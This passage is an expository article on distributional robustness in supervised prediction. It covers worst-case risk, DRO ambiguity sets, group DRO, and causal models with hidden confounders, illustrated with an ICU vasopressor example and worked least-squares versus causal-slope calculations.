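# Distributional robustness of supervised predictors: why varied training data are needed to generalise to unseen shifts

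## Risk, distribution shift and the worst case

Distributional robustness is the ability of a predictive model to keep its error low when the data it is used on follow a different probability distribution from its training data. Researchers in statistics, machine learning and operations research study it for supervised prediction, where an analyst has many past examples of inputs $X$ with a response $Y$ and wants a function $f$ that predicts the response well from new inputs. The usual method picks the $f$ with the smallest average error on the past examples. This works if new cases resemble the old ones, but they often don't.

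In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) harmonised records of 334,812 intensive-care stays from four sources, one Dutch, one Swiss and two American, and trained neural networks to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a patient who goes on to have the event above one who does not (0.5 is guessing). The kidney-injury models scored between 0.826 and 0.885 on patients from the same source as their training data. When the researchers tested the model trained on the Dutch data on eICU, a database covering some 200 American hospitals, its AUROC fell by 0.210.

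A loss of this kind can also go unnoticed when patients in the new setting are easier to rank. A sepsis model trained on eICU scored 0.749 on eICU data and 0.769 on MIMIC, a database from a Boston hospital, but a model trained on MIMIC scored 0.824 there.

Hospitals differ in which patients they admit and how they care for them. A local sepsis protocol may prescribe a fixed set of tests whenever staff suspect infection, and a model can learn to detect the tests instead of the disease. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger et al., 2025) uses nine databases from three continents, covering about 400,000 patients. It also lists measuring hardware, record-keeping software, the rules for which patients enter a database, and variables that some hospitals barely record as possible sources of shift. One of its examples is vasopressors,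 drugs that raise blood pressure. That effect should hold in any hospital. Vasopressor use is also associated with higher mortality, because clinicians give the drugs to severely ill patients, but this association can change whenever treatment policy does.

### Risk, environments and covariate shift

The *risk* of a predictor $f$ under a distribution $P$ is its expected error there. With squared error, the default from here on,

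$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big].$$

The *least-squares predictor* minimises average squared error on the training data. It is the best-known example of *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which means minimising average training loss. With unlimited data and no restriction on the form of $f$, it equals the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$ under the training distribution.

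An *environment* is a source or condition of data with its own distribution. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, distinguishes the environments an analyst has observed, such as ten countries or the blocks of an economic time series up to today, from a much larger set that also includes unobserved ones, such as every other country or the economy's future. The task is to predict well across the larger set using data from the smaller one. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the predictor is later used on.

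The mildest kind is *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of $X$ changes but that of $Y$ given $X$ stays the same. An example is a hospital with older patients, provided that age and the other recorded inputs have the same implications there. Under squared error, a flexible predictor can be optimal in every environment, at least on inputs that the training data cover, because the conditional mean is the best prediction at every $x$ and is the same function everywhere. Problems arise when the predictor is too rigid to fit the whole curve or when inputs fall outside the training range. If the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ changes, no single function is best in all environments, and someone has to decide how to trade off performance between them.

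### The worst-case problem

One way to decide is to name a *shift set* $\mathcal{P}$, the test distributions against which the predictor should be protected, and to judge each predictor by its *worst-case risk*, the largest risk it has anywhere in the set. The *minimax predictor* solves

$$\min_{f}\; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big].$$

In operations research, minimising the worst-case risk over a shift set $\mathcal{P}$ is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. They call the shift set an ambiguity set, while other authors call it an "uncertainty set" or "perturbation class". Least squares is the special case in which $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the training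 distribution.

Protecting against every possible distribution does not give a useful predictor. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains all distributions, then for any $f$ some of them put $Y$ arbitrarily far from $f(X)$, so every predictor has infinite worst-case risk and the criterion cannot rank them. If $Y$ must lie between 0 and 1, the minimax predictor answers ½ for every patient, with worst-case risk ¼, since any other answer is more than ½ away from one end of the interval. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) also note in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that generalisation is impossible if the test distribution may be arbitrary. Some restriction on the shift set therefore has to come from outside the data, and the guarantee covers only the shifts that satisfy it.

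### A ball around the training distribution

The most common restriction is to let $\mathcal{P}$ contain every distribution $Q$ with $D(Q, P_0) \le \rho$, where $P_0$ is the training distribution, $D$ is a measure of discrepancy and $\rho$ is a chosen radius. The shifts this protects against depend heavily on $D$.

One family is the φ-divergences, $D_\varphi(Q, P_0) = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\varphi(r)]$, where $r$ is the ratio of the density of $Q$ to that of $P_0$ and $\varphi$ is a convex function with $\varphi(1) = 0$. Taking $\varphi(t) = t \log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe the resulting problem as a game. An adversary gives each training example a weight $r(x, y) \ge 0$ to maximise the weighted loss, subject to the weights averaging 1 and $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\varphi(r)]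 \le \rho$. The learner then minimises that loss. So the ball protects against changes in the mix of cases, such as a higher proportion of patients whom the model gets wrong.

Robustness over a ball defined by Kullback–Leibler or a similar divergence does not protect against new cases, because the ball contains no distribution that puts probability where the training distribution has none (*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, 2016). Around a finite sample, the adversary can only reweight the patients already in the file.

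Reweighting each example separately also allows too many shifts, and Hu and colleagues proved that for classifiers the worst-case error then depends only on the training error. Take a classifier that gets 10% of training patients wrong, and use $\varphi(t) = (t-1)^2$ with radius 0.25. The worst reweighting counts each misclassified patient 2.5 times and each of the others five-sixths of a time, which raises the error rate to 25%, whichever patients the classifier gets wrong. Ranking classifiers by worst-case error therefore gives the same order as ranking them by training error (as long as the worst case stays below 100%), so minimising either one selects the same classifier. In regression with squared error, the ball does change the fitted model. It acts like a steeper loss that penalises large errors more, and Hu and colleagues warn that a few outliers can then dominate the fit.

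The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, one must move probability mass to turn one distribution into another. A Wasserstein ball can therefore include distributions that put mass where the sample has none. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) argues that such balls, properly calibrated, form meaningful confidence sets for the true distribution, which Kullback–Leibler balls typically fail to do. At radius zero, the problem is ordinary averaging over the sample. At a large enough radius, according to *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018), the ball contains every single-point distribution on the allowed range, so the analyst must again guard against every value in that range.

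Ridge regression can protect a linear predictor against small shifts in its inputs. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, consider test inputs that carry extra independent measurement noise $\xi$, with $\mathbb{E}[\xi_k^2] \le \gamma$ for each input $k$. For a linear predictor with coefficients $b$, the noise adds $\sum_k \mathbb{E}[\xi_k^2]\, b_k^2$ to the risk, so the worst case adds $\gamma \sum_k b_k^2$. This is the ridge penalty, which statisticians have long used to keep coefficients small.

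All these balls share a weakness, because a distance measures the size of a shift but not its cause. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* that a ball large enough to cover the relevant structured shifts may contain others that the data-generating mechanism could never produce, while a smaller ball may leave out relevant ones. If a hospital installs monitors that read every blood pressure 10 mmHg too high, for example, the whole population moves a long way in Wasserstein distance. A ball wide enough to include this shift also includes distributions that move unrelated inputs just as far, and protecting against those reduces accuracy for no benefit.

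### Mixtures of the training groups

A second approach builds the shift set out of the training data's own subdivisions. In *group DRO*, as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set it up, the training distribution is a mixture of $m$ known groups with distributions $P_1, \dots, P_m$, and the shift set contains every other mixture of them:

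$$\mathcal{P} = \Big\{ \textstyle\sum_{g} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\ \sum_g q_g = 1 \Big\}.$$

The risk of a mixture is the weighted average of the group risks. An average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so the worst-case risk over the infinite set of mixtures is the largest group risk. Group labels are needed only during training.

Sagawa and colleagues chose the groups to isolate correlations that they expected to break. They trained networks to predict hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and formed groups from hair colour and gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. Ordinary training gave 94.8% average test accuracy and 41.1% in the worst group. Group DRO at first also gave 41.1% in the worst group, because a large network can fit every training image, which makes the training loss zero in every group. The two methods differed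 in worst-group accuracy only with a much stronger penalty on the weights, when group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%. Group DRO's average accuracy was then about two points lower than that of ordinary training.

This set protects against changes in the proportions of known groups, but unlike a φ-divergence set, it does not let the adversary reweight individual examples. It does not protect against a new group unless that group is a mixture of the known ones. If the groups are hospitals, the set includes a new hospital that blends the patients and practices of the old ones, but not one with its own treatment protocol. Rockenschaub and colleagues ran a similar experiment, training on three sources and testing on the fourth. Of the five specialised methods they tested, only group DRO never did significantly worse than plain pooled training. It did significantly better in 2 of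 12 comparisons, at a lenient 10% threshold.

Minimising the worst-case risk can needlessly protect a group that is merely noisy, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns about groups with heavy label noise. If the noise variance is 1 in group A and 9 in group B, no predictor can have a worst-case risk below 9 with squared error. Once the risk in B is 9, the worst-case risk is the same whether the risk in A is 1 or 8.

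### Distributions produced by interventions

The remaining approach models how a shift arises, using a *structural causal model*. This is a set of equations, one per variable, that specify how each variable is produced from its causes and some noise. An *intervention* replaces one or more equations and leaves the others unchanged. The shift set is then all the distributions that a chosen class of interventions can generate.

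The vasopressor example fits into a small diagram. Draw three circles: $H$, the severity of a patient's illness; $X$, the vasopressor dose; and $Y$, a score for the patient's condition the next day, with higher meaning worse. One arrow runs from $X$ to $Y$, since the drug affects the patient. Two more run from $H$, to $X$ and to $Y$, since severity influences both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Nobody records $H$, which makes it a *hidden confounder*, an unobserved variable that affects both the inputs and the response. As equations, in the form that Christiansen and colleagues use,

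$$H := \varepsilon_H, \qquad X := h_2(H, \varepsilon_X), \qquad Y := f_0(X) + h_1(H, \varepsilon_Y),$$

with independent noise terms $\varepsilon$. The function $f_0$, by which the inputs enter the equation for the response, is the *causal function*. Christiansen and colleagues treat the model as a device for describing training and test distributions, and don't require its arrows to be right in every other respect.

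Robustness to a class of interventions can protect against shifts of any size, including distributions far from the training data by every usual measure. The monitors that read 10 mmHg high change only one equation, so the analyst can guard against that change without guarding against everything equally distant. The class doesn't cover changes in the equations it holds fixed. Christiansen and colleagues allow no direct interventions on $Y$ or $H$, so a hospital that records the outcome differently or admits sicker patients can fall outside their set. The linear model of Rothenhäusler and colleagues is more permissive and lets an observed variable shift $X$, $Y$ and $H$. A class that allows interventions of unlimited strength gives needless protection. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that perturbations are seldom arbitrarily large in practice, and guarding against all of them reduces accuracy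 on ordinary data. Their anchor regression bounds the strength and takes the directions of shift from the training data.

### Why a hidden confounder makes this more than covariate shift

An intervention on $X$ sounds like covariate shift, since it alters only the equation for the inputs. With a hidden confounder it can be something worse. Write the distribution of the response given a dose as an average over severities:

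$$P(Y \mid X = x) = \sum_h P(Y \mid X = x, H = h)\, P(H = h \mid X = x).$$

The intervention does not change the first factor. The second factor describes how ill a patient is likely to be given their dose, which depends on how doctors choose doses.

As an example with invented numbers, let $H$, $\varepsilon_X$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, where $H$ is severity. Let the dose be $X := H + \varepsilon_X$ and the score be $Y := -0.5X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$, with lower scores being better. Each unit of the drug improves the score by half a point. But a patient who receives dose $x$ has expected severity $x/2$, so the conditional mean is $-0.5x + 2(x/2) = +0.5x$, and the least-squares predictor predicts worse scores at higher doses. This is correct at the first hospital, where the predictor's risk is 3. Now suppose a second hospital sets doses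 by a protocol that ignores severity but gives $X$ the same distribution. The conditional mean is now $-0.5x$, and the risk of the least-squares predictor rises from 3 to 7. A predictor with the causal slope of $-0.5$ has risk 5 at both hospitals, which is worse than least squares at the first and better at the second.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) classifies distribution shifts by which variables a hidden variable affects. If it affects only $X$, and $X$ causes $Y$, a change in its distribution produces covariate shift. If it affects only $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X$, the change produces label shift, in which the distribution of $Y$ changes but that of $X$ given $Y$ does not. If it affects both, the distributions of $X$, of $Y$, and of each given the other can all change at once. Only the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ given the hidden variable stays fixed, which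 doesn't help when the hidden variable can't be observed. In the paper's simulation, $Y$ increases with $X$ within every environment, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downward.

According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ are common in tabular data, such as hospital records, because of missing variables and hidden confounders, whereas most shifts in computer vision are in $X$, since people label the same picture the same way wherever it comes from.

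Once an analyst has chosen a shift set, two questions remain. The first is which predictor is minimax and how much higher the worst-case risk of least squares is. The second is whether that predictor can be found from the training data. Christiansen and colleagues make the second question precise. Training data permit generalisation to a class of interventions if, for any tolerance, a single function comes within that tolerance of the lowest possible worst-case risk in *every* model that matches the training distribution. The vasopressor example fails this test. A rival model with no confounder, $Y := 0.5X$ plus independent normal noise of variance 3, produces the same joint distribution of doses and scores at the first hospital, but under that model the least-squares predictor's risk would stay at 3 after the change to the new protocol. No number of additional records from the first hospital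 could distinguish the two models.

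## How far least squares falls short of the minimax predictor

In the vasopressor example, the least-squares predictor had risk 3 at the first hospital and 7 at the second, which set doses by protocol, while the causal slope had risk 5 at both. Christiansen and colleagues split the risk of any predictor into three terms, which account for these numbers and show what least squares gains from its training data and how a shift can remove that gain.

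### Splitting the risk

In their model, $Y = f_0(X) + \xi$. The *response noise* $\xi = h_1(H, \varepsilon_Y)$ contains everything that affects $Y$ apart from the inputs, and its mean is zero. Because it contains the hidden confounder, it can be correlated with $X$. A predictor $f$ makes the error $Y - f(X) = (f_0(X) - f(X)) + \xi$. Squaring this and averaging over the distribution that an intervention $i$ produces gives

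$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[(f_0(X)-f(X))^2\big]}_{\text{distance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\xi^2\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{2\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[\xi\,(f_0(X)-f(X))\big]}_{\text{confounding}}.$$

The noise term has no subscript $i$ because interventions on the inputs do not change $H$ or $\varepsilon_Y$. For the causal function, the distance and confounding terms are both zero, so its risk is $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]$ under every intervention on the inputs, however strong. Because the distance term is never negative, a predictor can have lower risk than the causal function only if its confounding term is negative and outweighs its distance term. This requires the predictor to differ from $f_0$ in a direction in which $X$ helps to predict $\xi$.

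Least squares makes this trade whenever it lowers the training error. In the vasopressor example, $\xi = 2H + \varepsilon_Y$ has variance 5, the causal slope is $-0.5$ and the least-squares slope is $+0.5$. The two predictions differ by $X$, so the distance term is $\mathbb{E}[X^2] = 2$. The confounding term is $-2\,\mathbb{E}[\xi X] = -4$, because patients on high doses tend to be very ill. The expected squared error is therefore $2 + 5 - 4 = 3$. At the second hospital the doses have the same distribution, so the distance term is still 2. But dose is independent of severity there, so the confounding term is zero and the error rises to $2 + 5 = 7$.

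The confounding term also covers inputs that the response causes. Christiansen and colleagues consider a model in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, and rewrite it so that the noise in $Y$ acts as the hidden confounder. For example, a drug that staff give only to patients who have developed sepsis is an excellent predictor of sepsis, so least squares will use it. The causal function leaves it out, since the drug did not cause the sepsis. The confounding term contains everything least squares gains from the drug, and a change in prescribing can remove that gain.

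### One input, worked in full

The protocol destroyed the link between dose and severity. A shift can also leave that link intact and still do damage, by making the distance term larger. The smallest example has one input and one shift variable:

$$X = A + n, \qquad Y = X + u.$$

The causal slope is 1. The noise terms $n$ and $u$, where $u$ is the response noise, each have mean 0 and variance 2. Their covariance is 1, so the input is confounded. In the training data $A = 0$. At test time $A$ can vary independently of $n$ and $u$, with $\mathbb{E}[A^2]$ up to a limit $m$ set by how large a shift the analyst wants to guard against.

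Take a linear predictor with slope $b$ and write $d = b - 1$ for its departure from the causal slope. The distance term is $d^2(\mathbb{E}[A^2] + 2)$, the noise term is 2, and the confounding term is $-2d$, since $\mathbb{E}[Xu] = \mathbb{E}[nu] = 1$. The risk is

$$R(b) = d^2\big(\mathbb{E}[A^2] + 2\big) - 2d + 2.$$

It increases with $\mathbb{E}[A^2]$, so the worst case is always $\mathbb{E}[A^2] = m$.

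Least squares is fitted only to data with $A = 0$, so it minimises $2d^2 - 2d + 2$. This gives $d = \tfrac12$, a slope of 1.5 with a training risk of 1.5 and a worst-case risk of $1.5 + 0.25m$. The causal slope has $d = 0$ and risk 2 for every $m$. The minimax slope minimises the worst-case risk $d^2(m+2) - 2d + 2$, which gives $d = 1/(2+m)$. Its slope is therefore $1 + 1/(2+m)$, and its worst-case risk is $2 - 1/(2+m)$.

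| Largest shift $m$ | Least squares: worst-case risk | Causal slope: worst-case risk | Minimax: worst-case risk | Minimax slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 18 | 6 | 2 | 1.95 | 1.05 |

At $m = 0$ least squares is the minimax predictor. At $m = 2$ it ties with the causal slope, and a slope halfway between them beats both by 0.25. At $m = 18$ least squares has three times the risk of the causal slope, whose risk is within 0.05 of the best possible.

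The risk of least squares exceeds the minimax risk by $m^2/(4(2+m))$, which grows without limit, by roughly a quarter of a unit for each unit of $m$ once $m$ is large. The risk of the causal slope exceeds it by $1/(2+m)$, which is largest when nothing shifts, at 0.5, and shrinks as the shifts grow.

The two predictors tie when the variance added by the shift equals the variance of $X$ in training, which is 2. If the covariance of $n$ and $u$ were $c$ instead of 1, both shortfalls would be multiplied by $c^2$ and the tie would stay at $m = 2$. The strength of the confounding therefore affects how much the choice between the predictors matters, but not which one is better.

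On data like the training data ($A = 0$), the minimax slope of 1.25 has risk 1.625, compared with 1.5 for least squares, so the analyst accepts 0.125 more risk there to reduce the worst-case risk by 0.25. Computing that slope also requires the covariance of $n$ and $u$, which cannot be determined from the training data in this example.

### Shifts that make the causal function minimax

In the example, the minimax slope approached the causal slope only as $m$ grew, but for some other shift sets the causal function is exactly minimax. Rothenhäusler and colleagues start from the long-known result that the causal coefficients of a linear model minimise worst-case risk over all interventions on variables other than $Y$. Bühlmann traces the idea behind this result to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who recognised in 1943 that the distribution of a response given its direct causes stays the same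 when outside forces disturb those causes. Christiansen and colleagues extend the result to models with hidden confounders and to much smaller shift sets.

They call an intervention *confounding-removing* if it makes $X$ independent of $H$. A protocol that ignores severity does this, and so does a randomised trial. If the shift set contains even one such intervention, the causal function is a minimax predictor. Under that intervention the confounding term vanishes for every predictor, so every predictor has a worst-case risk of at least $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]$. The causal function has a risk of exactly $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]$ under every intervention in the set, so its worst-case risk is the lowest possible.

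A single plausible hospital that sets doses by protocol is enough to make the causal slope optimal in the worst case, even if least squares would predict better at a thousand other hospitals in the shift set that set doses by severity. Some readers will take this as a reason to use the causal function, and others as a reason to distrust the worst-case criterion.

The result allows minimax predictors other than the causal function. Suppose that the second hospital gives no vasopressors, so that $X = 0$ for every patient. A constant is independent of severity, so this is a confounding-removing intervention. Every line through the origin predicts 0 there and has risk 5. The least-squares predictor therefore has risks 3 and 5 in the two hospitals, and the causal slope has risk 5 in both. Both predictors are minimax, but least squares is better because its risk is lower in the first hospital.

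For linear predictors, the causal function is the unique minimax predictor if the interventions can make the inputs vary without limit in every direction at once. Formally, for any bound, some intervention in the set must make the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}_i[XX^\top]$ exceed it. This eigenvalue is the mean square of $X$ along the direction in which it is smallest. The set of all shifts of $X$ by arbitrary amounts meets the condition. For any coefficient vector other than the causal one, the distance term then grows without limit, and the confounding term cannot grow as fast.

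The condition on directions matters once there are two inputs. If only $X_1$ can shift without limit, its coefficient must be the causal one, because any other would make the worst-case error unbounded. The coefficient of $X_2$ need not be causal. If $X_2$ never shifts and is correlated with the response noise, the minimax predictor still uses that correlation.

### How far apart the two can be

When the causal function is not minimax, Christiansen and colleagues bound how far from it a better predictor can be. If the worst-case risk of $f$ is no higher than that of the causal function, then under every intervention in the set

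$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[(f_0(X) - f(X))^2\big] \le 4\operatorname{Var}(\xi).$$

To see why, let $D^2$ be the distance term and $\sigma^2 = \operatorname{Var}(\xi)$. The confounding term is at least $-2D\sigma$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large the average product of two variables can be. The risk of $f$ is therefore at least $D^2 + \sigma^2 - 2D\sigma = (D - \sigma)^2$. If the risk is at most $\sigma^2$, then $D$ is at most $2\sigma$.

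If the inputs determine $\xi$ completely, the predictor $f_0 + 2\xi$ errs by $-\xi$ wherever the causal function errs by $\xi$, so the two have equal risk and are as far apart as the bound allows. With weaker confounding the bound is loose. In the one-input example it is 8, while the distance term of the minimax slope is $1/(2+m)$, which is never above 0.5. A predictor within the bound can still have a high risk. At $m = 18$, least squares has a distance term of 5 and a risk three times that of the causal slope.

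### Planning for the wrong shifts

A minimax predictor that differs from the causal function depends on the analyst having planned for the right set of shifts. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if the real shifts all belong to the planned set, the minimax predictor's worst-case risk over them is no higher than the causal function's. This is because the causal function has the same risk under every intervention on the inputs, and the minimax predictor has at most that risk anywhere in the planned set. If some real shifts fall outside the planned set, the minimax predictor can do worse than the causal function, even when everything is linear. In their counterexample, the planned shifts add a constant between 0 and $K$ to a single input. If the input and the response noise are positively correlated, the minimax slope for this set differs from the causal slope, so the minimax predictor's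 risk grows without bound as the constant increases beyond $K$.

The one-input example shows how much error in the planned shift size is tolerable. Suppose an analyst plans for $m = 2$ and uses the slope 1.25. When the real shift has $\mathbb{E}[A^2] = a$, the risk is $1.625 + 0.0625a$. This stays below the causal slope's risk of 2 until $a$ reaches 6, three times the planned maximum. At $a = 18$ it is 2.75, which is worse than the causal slope but less than half the risk of least squares. In general, the slope planned for $m$ beats the causal slope until $a$ passes $2m + 2$. Overestimating the shifts adds less risk. When the real shift is 2, the slope planned for 18 has risk 1.91, and the best possible risk is 1.75.

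This margin can't fix a mistake about the kind of shift. If the new setting removes the correlation between $n$ and $u$, the confounding term disappears and every slope other than 1 has a risk above 2, at any value of $a$. With no added variance, the slope 1.25 has risk 2.125 and least squares has risk 2.5. Both exceed 2 by a small amount, but the excess grows with the spread of $X$.

Planning for too small a set of shifts may be acceptable if there is good reason to think that real shifts will not be much larger, and Christiansen and colleagues read their result the same way. If the size of the shifts is unknown, the causal function has the advantage that its risk is the same whatever their size, provided that they act only on the inputs.

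### When least squares is good enough

Without confounding, an intervention on the inputs produces only covariate shift, and a least-squares fit of the right form converges to the causal function as the sample grows. What is left is sampling error, and *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) gives a bound for it. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameters under which the observed data are most probable, and with normal noise of constant variance it coincides with least squares. If the model has the correct form, its excess loss on the test distribution falls, up to logarithmic factors, as

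$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases and $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information matrices of the training and test distributions. In linear regression with normal noise these are proportional to $\mathbb{E}[XX^\top]$. With one input whose mean square is 2 in training and 20 at test, the ratio is 10, so the model needs ten times as many training cases as it would without the shift. The paper also proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. That includes importance weighting, which counts training cases more heavily if they resemble the test data. Importance weighting is for models of the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, and it wastes data when the form is right.

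More data help here, unlike in the confounded case. In the confounded one-input example, the shortfall of $m^2/(4(2+m))$ remains even with infinitely many training cases.

Least squares is also adequate under confounding if the shifts are small relative to the spread of the training inputs. At $m = 0.2$, a tenth of the training variance, its worst-case risk in the example is 1.55. The minimax risk is lower by less than 0.005, which is too small a gain to justify giving up a simple method.

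Training data that already contain shifts offer a third reason to be content with it. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example in which a recorded variable $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and

$$X := A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y := X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y,$$

with independent standard normal $H$, $\varepsilon_X$ and $\varepsilon_Y$. One may think of $A$ as marking two hospitals. The causal slope is 1, and least squares on the pooled data gives 5/3. An analyst who first subtracts the average difference between the hospitals, as people often do to "correct for" site, gets a slope of 2. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that each of these is minimax for some shift set. The slope of 2 is minimax for no shift at all, the least-squares slope for shifts of $X$ up to 1 in size, which is the size present in training, and the causal slope for shifts of any size.

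Correcting for site therefore removes some protection against shifts. According to the equations, the pooled least-squares slope has lower risk than the causal slope for shifts of up to 2 units, while the site-corrected slope has lower risk only up to about 1.4. Similarly, in the one-input example, least squares would have found the slope 1.25, the minimax slope for $m = 2$, if the training data had included shifts with $\mathbb{E}[A^2] = 2$. But least squares cannot protect against larger shifts than those in the training data. That requires an estimator designed to move further towards the causal slope.

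### Are causal predictors too conservative?

The objection that real interventions are rarely strong enough to justify the causal function still stands. Kania and Wit (2022), in *Causal Regularization*, describe the trade-off similarly. Least squares has the lowest risk on the training distribution but limited guarantees elsewhere, while causal models have the best guarantees but higher training risk. If every hospital in the vasopressor example doses as the first one does, the causal slope predicts worse than least squares.

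The objection is stronger when the hidden confounder shifts. Suppose that a new hospital doses in the old way but its patients are sicker, with average severity $t$ instead of 0. The causal slope does not use the information about severity contained in the dose and has risk $5 + 4t^2$, whereas least squares uses it and has risk $3 + t^2$. At $t = 1$ the risks are 9 and 4. The causal function has constant risk only while the noise term is fixed, and here the noise shifts with $t$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues found the same pattern in their own example, where least squares outperformed the direct causal effect at every size of shift in the hidden variable. Worst-case risk is therefore not enough to justify preferring the causal function, because the worst case may come from an intervention on $H$.

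Evidence from real data also favours the objectors. *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compares models trained only on features that have a causal influence on the target with models trained on all features, across 16 prediction tasks on tabular data. On every task, the models with all features were more accurate in both the original domain and the new one. The drop in accuracy between domains was also no smaller for the causal models. Methods designed for causal generalisation did no better than standard predictors trained on the causal features, and the findings held in checks where some variables were misclassified.

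This result has two compatible explanations. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that some non-causal features in these datasets kept a stable relationship with the target, which helped models that used them, while several supposedly causal features had unstable relationships with it. The paper criticises the study for not checking stability before choosing features, and concludes that these data violated the assumptions of causal generalisation, which does not show that the theory is wrong. Reddy and colleagues attribute the result to shifts in hidden confounders. A feature that doesn't cause the outcome can still carry information about a confounder that does, as the dose does in the example with sicker patients. In their simulation, adding such a feature to a linear regression improved its predictions in new environments.

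Nastl and Hardt's comparison is also only an indirect test of the propositions. A standard predictor trained only on causal features is still fitted to minimise average error, so with a hidden confounder it does not recover the causal function, as in the vasopressor example. And the propositions concern the worst case over a set of interventions, whereas the study measured accuracy in the new domains in its datasets.

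Even so, the study is a good reason not to discard predictive features just because they aren't causal. If shifts in real tabular data were mostly strong interventions on the inputs, models restricted to causal features should have won at least some of the 16 comparisons. They won none, which suggests that the shifts were mild or came through hidden variables. In either case, according to the theory, the causal function is not the best choice.

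## Why one training distribution is not enough

In the one-input example, an analyst can compute the least-squares slope from the training data. The slopes that did better under large shifts all depended on the causal slope, which nobody observes. Whether the analyst can recover the causal slope depends on which models could have produced the data.

### Observational equivalence

Two models are *observationally equivalent* if they produce the same distribution of the observed variables in every training environment. The vasopressor model with hidden severity and the alternative model with no confounder are an example. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, require only that the means, variances and covariances agree, because these determine the squared-error risk of a linear predictor.

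Christiansen and colleagues build their definition of generalisation on this idea. To state it formally, let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of models that the analyst considers possible, $\mathcal{F}$ the set of functions available as predictors, and $\mathcal{I}$ the class of interventions to guard against. Write $P_M$ for the training distribution that the true model $M$ produces, and $W_{\tilde M}(f)$ for the worst-case risk of a predictor $f$ over $\mathcal{I}$ when the data come from the model $\tilde M$. The pair $(P_M, \mathcal{M})$ *admits distribution generalisation* to $\mathcal{I}$ if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a function $f_\varepsilon$ in $\mathcal{F}$ such that every model $\tilde M$ in $\mathcal{M}$ with $P_{\tilde M} = P_M$ satisfies

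$$W_{\tilde M}(f_\varepsilon) \;-\; \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}} W_{\tilde M}(f) \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The second term is the lowest worst-case risk that someone who knew $\tilde M$ could achieve, but the analyst has to choose $f_\varepsilon$ without knowing which of the equivalent models is true.

The definition takes $P_M$ as known exactly, so sample size does not affect the answer, but the choice of $\mathcal{M}$ does. If an analyst rules out hidden confounding in the vasopressor example, only the rival model remains, and least squares generalises. This guarantee depends on the analyst being right to rule out confounding.

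### Three models, one data set

The one-input example, with a general causal slope $\beta$, is

$$X = A + n, \qquad Y = \beta X + u,$$

where $n$ has variance 2 and $A = 0$ in training. If the noise is normal with mean zero, the training distribution comes down to three numbers. With the values used so far, the variance of $X$ is 2, the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is 3 and the variance of $Y$ is 6. The first of these gives the variance of $n$. The other two have to determine $\beta$, $\operatorname{Cov}(n,u)$ and $\operatorname{Var}(u)$ through

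$$2\beta + \operatorname{Cov}(n,u) = 3, \qquad 2\beta^2 + 2\beta\operatorname{Cov}(n,u) + \operatorname{Var}(u) = 6.$$

These are two equations in three unknowns, and they have a solution for every value of $\beta$. The table lists three solutions, along with the result of guarding against shifts of up to $\mathbb{E}[A^2] = 18$.

| Causal slope | $\operatorname{Cov}(n,u)$ | $\operatorname{Var}(u)$ | Minimax slope at $m = 18$ | Its worst-case risk | Worst-case risk of least squares |
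|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.05 | 1.95 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 6 |

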